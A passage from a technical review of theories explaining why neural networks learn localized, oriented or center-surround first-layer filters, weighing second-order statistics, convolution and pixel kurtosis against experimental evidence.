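The labels enter only through $u_i^Tb$. If they had exactly zero correlation with the patches, this factor would vanish and the network would learn nothing. In any finite dataset, however, some correlation remains by chance. Its typical size is proportional to $\lambda_i$, because a component that varies more also produces larger accidental correlations. This cancels one power of $\lambda_i$ in the denominator:

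$$e_i\;\propto\;\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

An example with $\eta=0.5$ and three components, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.01, shows why the middle of the profile rises. In photographs, these components would run from coarse to fine. The table gives each component's entry in the profile relative to the strongest component's.

| Steps | $\lambda^2=1$ | $\lambda^2=0.25$ | $\lambda^2=0.01$ |
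|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.94 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 10 |

At first the layer responds mostly to the coarsest component, which gradient descent learns fastest. By step 10 it responds most to the middle component, and its response to the finest has barely begun to grow. As training continues indefinitely, each entry becomes proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, which is whitening. A network that stops earlier has whitened only its strongest components, so its profile peaks in the middle. Atick and Redlich's retinal filter has a similar shape, but its fall at high frequencies is caused by noise rather than limited training time.

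### How well the theory holds up

Chowers and Weiss fitted the formula to real, nonlinear networks by fixing the learning rate and searching for the number of steps $t$ that gave the best match. The average correlations were 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 for five ImageNet models, compared with 0.1 for random initial filters. Because they chose $t$ to fit, these correlations are weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

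Altering the images gave more direct evidence. Multiplying one principal component of every patch by a constant changes that component's variance but adds no information about the labels. This altered the learned profile as the formula predicts. The outputs of trained first layers were also partly whitened. At a distance of 10 pixels, where complete whitening would make the correlation zero, it was about 0.2 for the outputs of learned filters and above 0.5 for the input colors and the outputs of random filters.

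The labels can still matter. When Chowers and Weiss sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten classes by their energy along one component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to around zero. Ordinary labels have almost no correlation with any single component, so they act like random labels in the theory.

Pixels 10 apart have a correlation above 0.5, which violates the derivation's assumption that the patches of an image are uncorrelated. The proof also treats the chance correlations as almost exactly proportional to $\lambda_i$ in a large dataset. But as the dataset grows, their random spread shrinks only as fast as their average size, staying at about three-quarters of it. The formula therefore gives the typical size of each entry, and a single run of the linear network could differ from it considerably. A real layer may follow the formula more closely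 because its filters receive different error signals, which average out some of the randomness.

In the linear network, every filter receives the same update. If the initial weights are small, all the filters end up nearly identical, so the theory cannot explain the variety of filters in real first layers.

The profile also doesn't determine the filters' shapes. As with whitening, one can rotate the filters among themselves without changing the profile, so filters of very different shapes can share it. Chowers and Weiss explain the frequency band of a layer, but not the localization or orientation of its filters. In VGG11, the filters are localized from the start because they are only 3 by 3.

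### Are oriented filters built into convolution?

Hadji and Wildes do try to explain orientation. They start from a standard fact about convolution. If the input is a complex wave with frequency vector $u$ and the kernel (the filter being convolved) is $h$, then

$$\int e^{iu\cdot(x-a)}h(a)\,da=e^{iu\cdot x}\int e^{-iu\cdot a}h(a)\,da$$

Convolving a complex sinusoid with a filter gives the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenfunction of convolution. Such waves extend over the whole image, but a network's filters are small, so Hadji and Wildes multiply the wave by a window that falls off from its center. A Gaussian window gives a Gabor function. They conclude that these are the natural filters for a convolutional network to learn, in every layer and from any data.

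The conclusion does not follow from the eigenfunction equation. An eigenfunction is an input that convolution only rescales, and the equation holds for any kernel $h$, including a center-surround filter or random weights, so it cannot explain why a learned kernel would be Gabor-like. To reach their conclusion, Hadji and Wildes also assume that training makes the filters span as much of the input as possible. Gabor functions can do that, but so can single-pixel filters or the random filters in the frozen networks.

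As evidence, they fitted a Gabor function to every convolutional filter in AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16, adjusting its frequency, orientation and width, and measured the root-mean-square error. In AlexNet the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in later ones. For comparison, a perfect Gabor function had an error of 0.04 after they added noise of about 6% of the range of its values. ResNet50 and VGG16 had larger errors than AlexNet in the first layer and similar errors in later layers.

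These fits are weak evidence. Many of the filters are 3 by 3, and a model with several adjustable parameters can come close to many sets of nine weights. At a frequency near zero, the model becomes a round blob, so a good fit does not establish that a filter is oriented. Hadji and Wildes report no fits to random kernels, which would show how much of the agreement comes from the model's flexibility. The errors also seem to be in the units of the weights. If so, layers with smaller weights would have smaller errors whatever their shapes. AlexNet's first layer had the worst fit of all its layers, even though its stripes are the easiest to see.

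### Linsker's networks and noise

Hadji and Wildes also cite Ralph Linsker's 1986 work as proof that convolutional networks learn oriented filters even from random noise. Linsker's description of the networks in *Perceptual Neural Organization* (1990) supports a narrower claim.

These networks had several layers and learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the activities of the two cells it joins are correlated. Each cell received input from a neighborhood in the layer before. The first layer received uncorrelated noise, which center-surround cells filtered before it reached the layers that became oriented. This filtering made the activities of nearby cells correlated. According to *Receptive Field and Feature Map Formation in the Primary Visual Cortex*, oriented cells appeared only in the seventh layer, after six layers of connections had produced center-surround cells.

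The center-surround cells had also developed from noise. *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity* traces them to structure in the initial distribution of connections. Neighboring cells draw on overlapping inputs, so their activities are correlated even when the inputs are not. Linsker's networks therefore show that neither shape requires natural images, but they cannot explain localization because their wiring was local from the beginning.

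Whether a layer in these networks became oriented or center-surround depended on two settings, the radius of the region that supplied each cell and the amount of correlation needed to strengthen a connection. The cells in a layer drew their connections from the same distribution, but unlike the units of a convolutional layer, they did not share weights. These results therefore don't show that convolution dictates orientation.

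Linsker's mathematical explanation also uses eigenfunctions, but of the covariance of activity in the preceding layer. The oriented solutions combine the first few eigenfunctions, which have the largest variance. This suggests a sounder version of Hadji and Wildes's argument. If the correlation between two inputs depends only on their separation, then multiplying by the covariance matrix is itself a convolution, and its eigenfunctions are waves. A learning rule that favors directions of high variance will produce those waves, and local wiring will confine them to a window. But this version depends on the statistics of the input. If the input is uncorrelated noise, every direction has the same variance, so the rule doesn't favor waves.

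### Filters in depthwise layers

The best evidence that convolutional networks learn structured filters beyond the first layer comes from depthwise-separable convolutions. An ordinary convolutional filter has a separate grid of weights for every input channel and adds up the results. A depthwise-separable layer first applies one spatial filter to each channel separately, then mixes the channels at each position without using neighboring pixels.

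Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million trained depthwise filters in each of two sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to reduce each filter to a single number. Filters with similar numbers had similar shapes. The main groups were on-center and off-center filters, crosses, and filters resembling the first derivative of a Gaussian, with a positive lobe beside a negative one. Over 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a recent image classifier, matched a shape the autoencoder could produce, compared with only 57% in ConvMixer, a noisier network.

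The groups appeared throughout the networks, as Hadji and Wildes would predict, but the most common shapes were center-surround, which their account would not predict. Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in the ordinary convolutional filters they inspected in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, whereas Hadji and Wildes had reported good Gabor fits throughout networks from two of these families. Both observations can be correct if a Gabor function fits formless 3-by-3 filters well, but then a good fit reveals little about a filter's structure. A likely reason depthwise filters have clearer structure than ordinary ones is that a depthwise filter does all the spatial filtering for its channel, while an ordinary filter's grids affect the output only through the sum of their responses.

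The structure also depends on the training data. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvMixer on only ten ImageNet classes, without regularization, so that it would memorize the images. Its filters showed no clear patterns, and neither did those of the same model trained on CIFAR-10. This counts against explaining the structure by convolution alone. In Chowers and Weiss's experiments, by contrast, memorizing random labels left the first layer's frequency profile almost unchanged. The two results are compatible because they concern different layers, and filters with the same frequency profile can have different shapes.

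In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) examined eight filters that can stand in for the thousands in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. They modeled the eight with scale-space theory, which derives Gaussian filters and their derivatives from symmetries that a visual system should respect. One filter is a Gaussian blob, and another sharpens the image by subtracting a Laplacian of Gaussian from it. The other six are first derivatives, four of them off-center by about half a pixel. ImageNet accuracy was almost as high with these idealized filters in place of the learned ones.

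All six derivative filters are aligned with the rows or columns of the pixel grid, unlike the Gabor-like filters in AlexNet and V1, which have a range of angles. The network can still detect edges at other angles, because the mixing step can combine the two directions. If $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the horizontal and vertical derivatives of a round Gaussian, then $\cos\theta\,g_x+\sin\theta\,g_y$ is its derivative in the direction $\theta$. Convolution therefore does not require a separate filter for each angle, and these networks' sensitivity to orientation may come partly from how they mix channels.

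### Four learning rules on small images

Hadji and Wildes expect oriented filters from any learning algorithm that makes the filters span the input. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained the same small convolutional network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with backpropagation and with three learning rules meant to be more biologically plausible. Leutenegger measured how Gabor-like the first-layer filters were by dividing the highest value in each filter's frequency spectrum by the average value. This ratio is high when a filter is concentrated on one frequency.

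The average ratio was 1.73 for untrained filters and between 1.73 and 1.99 for trained ones. Backpropagation had the highest value, but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.4 to 0.5. The filters looked like patches of opposing colors under every rule. (Leutenegger has since added a note that the paper's main result, a comparison with human brain scans, depends on the choice of analysis. The filter measurements do not use the brain data.)

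Training therefore did little to make individual filters more selective for frequency, although Chowers and Weiss found on the same image collection that it thoroughly changed the layer's profile. A layer can shift its overall sensitivity toward intermediate frequencies without any filter becoming a clean wave. But Leutenegger calls the ratio a coarse proxy, and it does not measure orientation or localization directly. Small images cannot fully explain the weak result, since Lindsey and colleagues' wide networks learned oriented filters from grayscale CIFAR-10 images.

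## Non-Gaussian inputs as the cause of localized filters

A convolutional filter covers only a small patch, so it is partly localized before training begins. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every pixel, so any localization has to come from training. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that units in such a layer can become localized if the images have the right higher-order statistics. This would fill a gap in Chowers and Weiss's account, which uses only second-order statistics and explains a layer's frequency band but not why its filters are localized.

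### Sharp edges and a Gaussian control

Ingrosso and Goldt made synthetic images by drawing a smooth random pattern $z$ from a Gaussian distribution and passing each pixel through an S-shaped function:

$$x_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{erf}(g\,z_{ij}/\sqrt2)}{Z(g)}$$

The constant $Z(g)$ keeps the variance of every pixel at 1. With a small gain $g$, the function is almost linear, and the images stay blurry and nearly Gaussian. A large gain pushes most pixels toward two extremes, which creates light and dark patches with sharp edges between them.

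The images were 28 by 28 pixels and came in two classes that differed in correlation length, the distance over which pixels resemble each other. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units learned to tell the classes apart with over 98% accuracy. About half of the units developed localized filters and detected the longer correlation length. The rest developed wave-like filters that covered the whole image and detected the shorter correlation length.

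The localized filters were spread across the image. In a one-dimensional version with 100 pixels and 301 units, they tiled the input. A convolutional network trained on the same task learned filters with much the same shape, with kernels either 9 or 59 pixels wide.

To measure localization, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio (IPR):

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

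If $n$ weights are equal and the others are zero, the ratio is $1/n$, so a filter with a single nonzero weight has a ratio of 1. A wave that covers a whole 28-by-28 image has a ratio of about 0.002. The ratio ignores position, so ten large weights give the same ratio whether they are scattered or side by side, and only a picture of the filter can show whether they form one region.

For the control, Ingrosso and Goldt drew Gaussian images with the same covariance as the sharpened images in each class. The network was only slightly less accurate on these, but none of its units became localized. Their weights became sums of waves instead, and the IPR stayed near zero throughout training. In this task, pairwise correlations are enough to solve the problem but not to produce localized filters.

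The network also learned the Gaussian statistics before the non-Gaussian ones. A theory that treats the inputs as Gaussian predicted the test error accurately early in training, then failed at about the time the IPR began to rise.

Ingrosso and Goldt held the output layer's weights fixed in these experiments. When they trained both layers, some units became localized early on but later also acquired a wave-like component.

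### The equation for one neuron

To find the mechanism, Ingrosso and Goldt reduced the network to one neuron and approximated its activation function by a cubic polynomial. With a small learning rate, its weights follow

$$\dot w=\frac1M\sum_{\mu}\left(c_2^\mu+3c_4q^\mu\right)C^\mu w+\frac{c_4}{M}\sum_\mu\Delta T^\mu w^{\otimes3}$$

where $\mu$ runs over the $M=2$ classes, $C^\mu$ is the covariance of the pixels in a class and $q^\mu=w^TC^\mu w$ is the variance of the neuron's summed input. The coefficients $c_2^\mu$ and $c_4$ depend on the label, the bias and the output weight. (The published equation omits the factor of 3, which makes no difference to the argument.)

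The array $\Delta T$ is the fourth-order cumulant:

$$\Delta T_{ijkl}=\langle x_ix_jx_kx_l\rangle-C_{ij}C_{kl}-C_{ik}C_{jl}-C_{il}C_{jk}$$

The entry $\Delta T_{abci}$ is the part of the correlation among four pixels that pairwise correlations do not account for. It is zero for Gaussian inputs. When all four indices refer to the same pixel and that pixel has a variance of 1, it equals the pixel's excess kurtosis. Entry $i$ of $\Delta T\,w^{\otimes3}$ is $\sum_{abc}\Delta T_{abci}w_aw_bw_c$.

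With the covariance term alone, a filter becomes a sum of a few waves, which extends over the whole image. Because the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, waves are eigenvectors of the covariance matrices, and the term makes each wave grow or shrink separately. A wave can persist only if its growth rate settles at exactly zero. All the growth rates depend on the same few numbers $q^\mu$, so only a few waves can meet this condition at once, and the others vanish.

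With the cumulant term, the neuron's filter became more localized as the gain increased. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the term and kept everything else, the IPR was negligible at every gain.

A tensor decomposition helps to explain why. Just as a covariance matrix is a sum of outer products of its eigenvectors, the cumulant is approximately a sum of outer products of vectors $u_k$, known as factors:

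$$\Delta T\approx\sum_k\gamma_k\,u_k\otimes u_k\otimes u_k\otimes u_k,\qquad \Delta T\,w^{\otimes3}\approx\sum_k\gamma_k\,(u_k\cdot w)^3\,u_k$$

Because the overlap is cubed, a factor that overlaps with the filter twice as much as another is reinforced eight times as strongly, so small differences in overlap quickly grow. For images with sharp edges, the leading factors are localized bumps that tile the input, whereas the eigenvectors of the covariance are waves. When Ingrosso and Goldt varied the correlation length, the width of the learned filter changed with that of the leading factor.

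A factor attracts the filter only if $c_4\gamma_k$ is positive. With the bias that Ingrosso and Goldt chose, $c_4$ is negative. The cumulant $\gamma_k$ is also negative when pixel values cluster at two extremes, so the product is positive. Heavy-tailed pixel values would make the cumulant positive and the product negative.

### Why the sign of the kurtosis matters

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2024), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out this dependence on sign for a single neuron with a rectifier. They assumed that distant pixels are nearly independent, that the statistics are the same everywhere, and that an image and its negative are equally likely. With labels of 0 for the short correlation length and 1 for the long one, the weights early in training follow

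$$\frac{2}{\tau}\,\dot w=\varphi\left(\frac{\Sigma_1w}{\sqrt{w^T\Sigma_1w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)w$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the two classes and $\tau$ sets the time scale. If pixels have a variance of 1, the quantity inside $\varphi$ is, for each pixel, its correlation $a$ with the neuron's summed input. Lufkin and colleagues call $\varphi$ the amplifier:

$$\varphi(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[X\,\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt2}\,\frac{a}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}\right)\right]$$

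Here $X$ is the value of a single pixel. The rest of the equation contains only second-order statistics, so higher-order statistics affect the weights only through the distribution of individual pixel values. Expanding the amplifier to third order, with $\kappa-3$ for the excess kurtosis of the pixels, gives

$$\varphi(a)\approx\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\left[a-\frac{\kappa-3}{6}\,a^3\right]$$

For Gaussian pixels the amplifier is exactly linear. Negative excess kurtosis makes it steeper than linear, which favors the pixels that already have the most influence on the neuron. If every pixel is either 1 or −1, the excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. A pixel with a correlation of 0.2 then gets about 1% more amplification than it would with Gaussian pixels, but one with a correlation of 0.8 gets 28% more. As a result, the region around the strongest weights grows faster than the rest. Positive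 excess kurtosis limits the growth of the strongest weights, and the filter ends up flat or wave-like.

Lufkin and colleagues therefore claim that sufficiently negative excess kurtosis in the pixels produces a localized filter and sufficiently positive excess kurtosis prevents one. They could not solve the equation for an exact threshold, so the claim rests partly on simulations. They trained the neuron on two families of synthetic data with adjustable kurtosis, using 30 random starts at each setting. The IPR was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and nearly zero when it was positive, and the two families gave similar curves.

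A harder test was to predict where the filter would form. The inputs were rows of pixels, each with a value of 1 or −1 that tended to match its neighbors. From 28 random starts, the equation predicted the exact position of the filter's peak 26 times. The other two predictions were far off. This is good evidence for the equation, which strictly applies only until the weights start to localize.

The theory also predicts that non-Gaussian inputs will not produce localized filters if their distribution is elliptical, meaning that its surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids. One example is Gaussian noise multiplied by a random overall contrast. It can have very heavy tails, but its non-Gaussianity comes from a single number shared by the whole image and has no local structure. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the covariances, elliptical inputs allow the neuron's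 weights to settle only into sinusoids. When they trained the neuron on three elliptical distributions, sinusoids fitted the resulting filters with errors of 4% to 10%. In one of the three, the neuron's summed input had infinite kurtosis, so a highly non-Gaussian response does not guarantee a localized filter.

The results carried over only partly to larger networks. With ten units and a fixed output layer, pixels with an excess kurtosis of −0.93 produced sharply localized filters, and pixels with an excess kurtosis of 3.28 produced wave-like ones. When the output weights could also change, negative kurtosis still produced localized filters, but they were less sharp and some units remained wave-like.

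### Kurtosis during ImageNet training

Classifiers trained on photographs appear to show the opposite. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, trained AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 on ImageNet and measured the excess kurtosis of the first-layer filters' outputs on random patches. It was near zero at first, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps in all three networks, and then leveled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor-like filters appeared during the same period and became sharper afterward.

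The timing is consistent with the networks learning higher-order statistics at this stage, but it does not show that these statistics cause the filters to form. Band-pass filters have heavy-tailed outputs on photographs however they arise, and even the PCA filters had them in Bell and Sejnowski's comparison. Some of the rise could therefore come from the shift toward intermediate frequencies that Chowers and Weiss explain with second-order statistics.

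Ricci and colleagues also asked how many samples an algorithm needs to find one non-Gaussian direction hidden in $d$-dimensional noise after whitening. FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, needs about $d^4$. Stochastic gradient descent on an ICA objective needs about $d^3$, or $d^2$ if the objective is suitably smoothed, which is thought to be the best an efficient algorithm can do. For a filter the size of AlexNet's, with $d=363$, $d^4$ is about 17 billion samples and $d^2$ is about 130,000. Photographs are easier than this worst case, and FastICA made progress on ImageNet patches with only $2d^2$ samples. These results make it plausible that gradient descent can find such directions quickly, but because the analysis uses an ICA objective, they do not explain why reducing classification error should lead a network toward them.

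### Pixels and filter outputs

The findings about kurtosis seem to conflict, but they concern different quantities.

| Finding | Kurtosis of | Excess kurtosis with localized filters |
|---|---|---|
| One-neuron theory of Lufkin and colleagues | Pixels | Negative |
| ICA on synthetic data, also by Lufkin and colleagues | Pixels | Positive (7.66) |
| Synthetic task of Ingrosso and Goldt | Summed inputs of localized units | Falls below zero during training |
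| ImageNet classifiers of Ricci and colleagues | Filter outputs | Rises above zero during training |

ICA can use excess kurtosis of either sign because its objective rewards any departure from a Gaussian. For the other rows, the sign matters, and the same image can give strongly negative or strongly positive values depending on the filter. For example, in an image made of patches in which every pixel is 1 or −1, the pixels have an excess kurtosis of −2. A small blob-shaped filter averages a few neighboring pixels, which usually match, so its output also clusters at two extremes and has negative excess kurtosis. If 5% of neighboring pairs straddle an edge, a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbor outputs 0 for 95% of pairs and 2 or −2 for the rest, which gives an excess kurtosis of 17.

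Positive kurtosis in the outputs of ImageNet filters is therefore compatible with a theory that requires negative kurtosis in the pixels, but it suggests that the synthetic tasks produce a different kind of filter than ImageNet does. Blob-shaped filters would produce the falling kurtosis seen in Ingrosso and Goldt's network, and Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not produce orientation selectivity. Ricci and colleagues list constructing synthetic data from which a network could learn filters that are both localized and oriented as an open challenge.

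Preprocessing makes the one-neuron theory harder to apply to real vision. Whitening or center-surround filtering turns pixel values into local differences, which have heavy tails, so the input to V1 probably falls outside the range in which the theory predicts localization. Lufkin and colleagues simulated inputs with center-surround filtering and obtained receptive fields with subfields, but found this case difficult to analyze.

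### Removing higher-order structure from photographs

Ingrosso and Goldt point out that ordinary fully connected networks do not develop localized filters when they learn to classify real photographs, even though photographs have many sharp edges. Non-Gaussian inputs are therefore not sufficient in practice. Iterative magnitude pruning is one way to obtain localized units from photographs. It repeatedly trains a network, deletes its smallest weights and resets the others to their values from early in training.

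Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare real images with a Gaussian control in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*. They trained fully connected networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and deleted 30% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds, leaving 2.8%. The surviving connections of many first-layer units were concentrated in small regions. In networks trained on Gaussian images designed to match the photographs' mean and covariance, the surviving connections had no obvious structure and were spread much more widely.

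Redman and colleagues' experiment is the closest counterpart to Ingrosso and Goldt's control that uses photographs, but its Gaussian inputs only partly matched the photographs' correlations. They fitted a separate Gaussian for each class and color channel, using about 100 images per class. That is too few to determine the correlations among 1,024 pixels, and separate fits ignore correlations between colors. Some of the difference could therefore come from second-order statistics. The experiment also measured which connections survived, not the shape of the filters.

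Redman and colleagues found that pruning made the units' summed inputs more heavy-tailed, and that each round tended to remove weights whose absence made those inputs less Gaussian. They see a conflict with Lufkin and colleagues' theory, which requires negative kurtosis, because they found positive kurtosis. But they measured the kurtosis of the summed inputs, while the theory's condition applies to the pixels.

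A direct test for convolutional networks would be to train them on photographs with scrambled phases, which keep their power spectrum but lose their edges, and then inspect the first-layer filters. The closest experiments do not settle the question. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021), Baradad, Wulff and colleagues trained a network based on AlexNet on several kinds of synthetic images, including noise with a power spectrum like that of photographs. The features they show for its third and fifth layers do not look like noise, but the shapes of the first-layer filters cannot be inferred from them. In *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), networks trained on spatially scrambled images learned first-layer filters with no obvious pattern. Spatial scrambling destroys the correlations between neighboring pixels along with the edges, so this result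 does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence for center-surround filters is clearer and points toward second-order statistics. *A Single Model Explains both Visual and Auditory Precortical Coding* (2016) describes an unsupervised model that learned essentially the same center-surround filters from photographs as from noise that shared only their $1/f$ spectrum. It learned filters one pixel wide from white noise, which has no correlations. The model's sparseness setting also shapes its filters, so its objective may be what makes them localized when the input is noise. Non-Gaussian inputs are thus unnecessary for localized center-surround filters in a model of this kind, though they may be necessary in a network whose objective does not favor sparseness.
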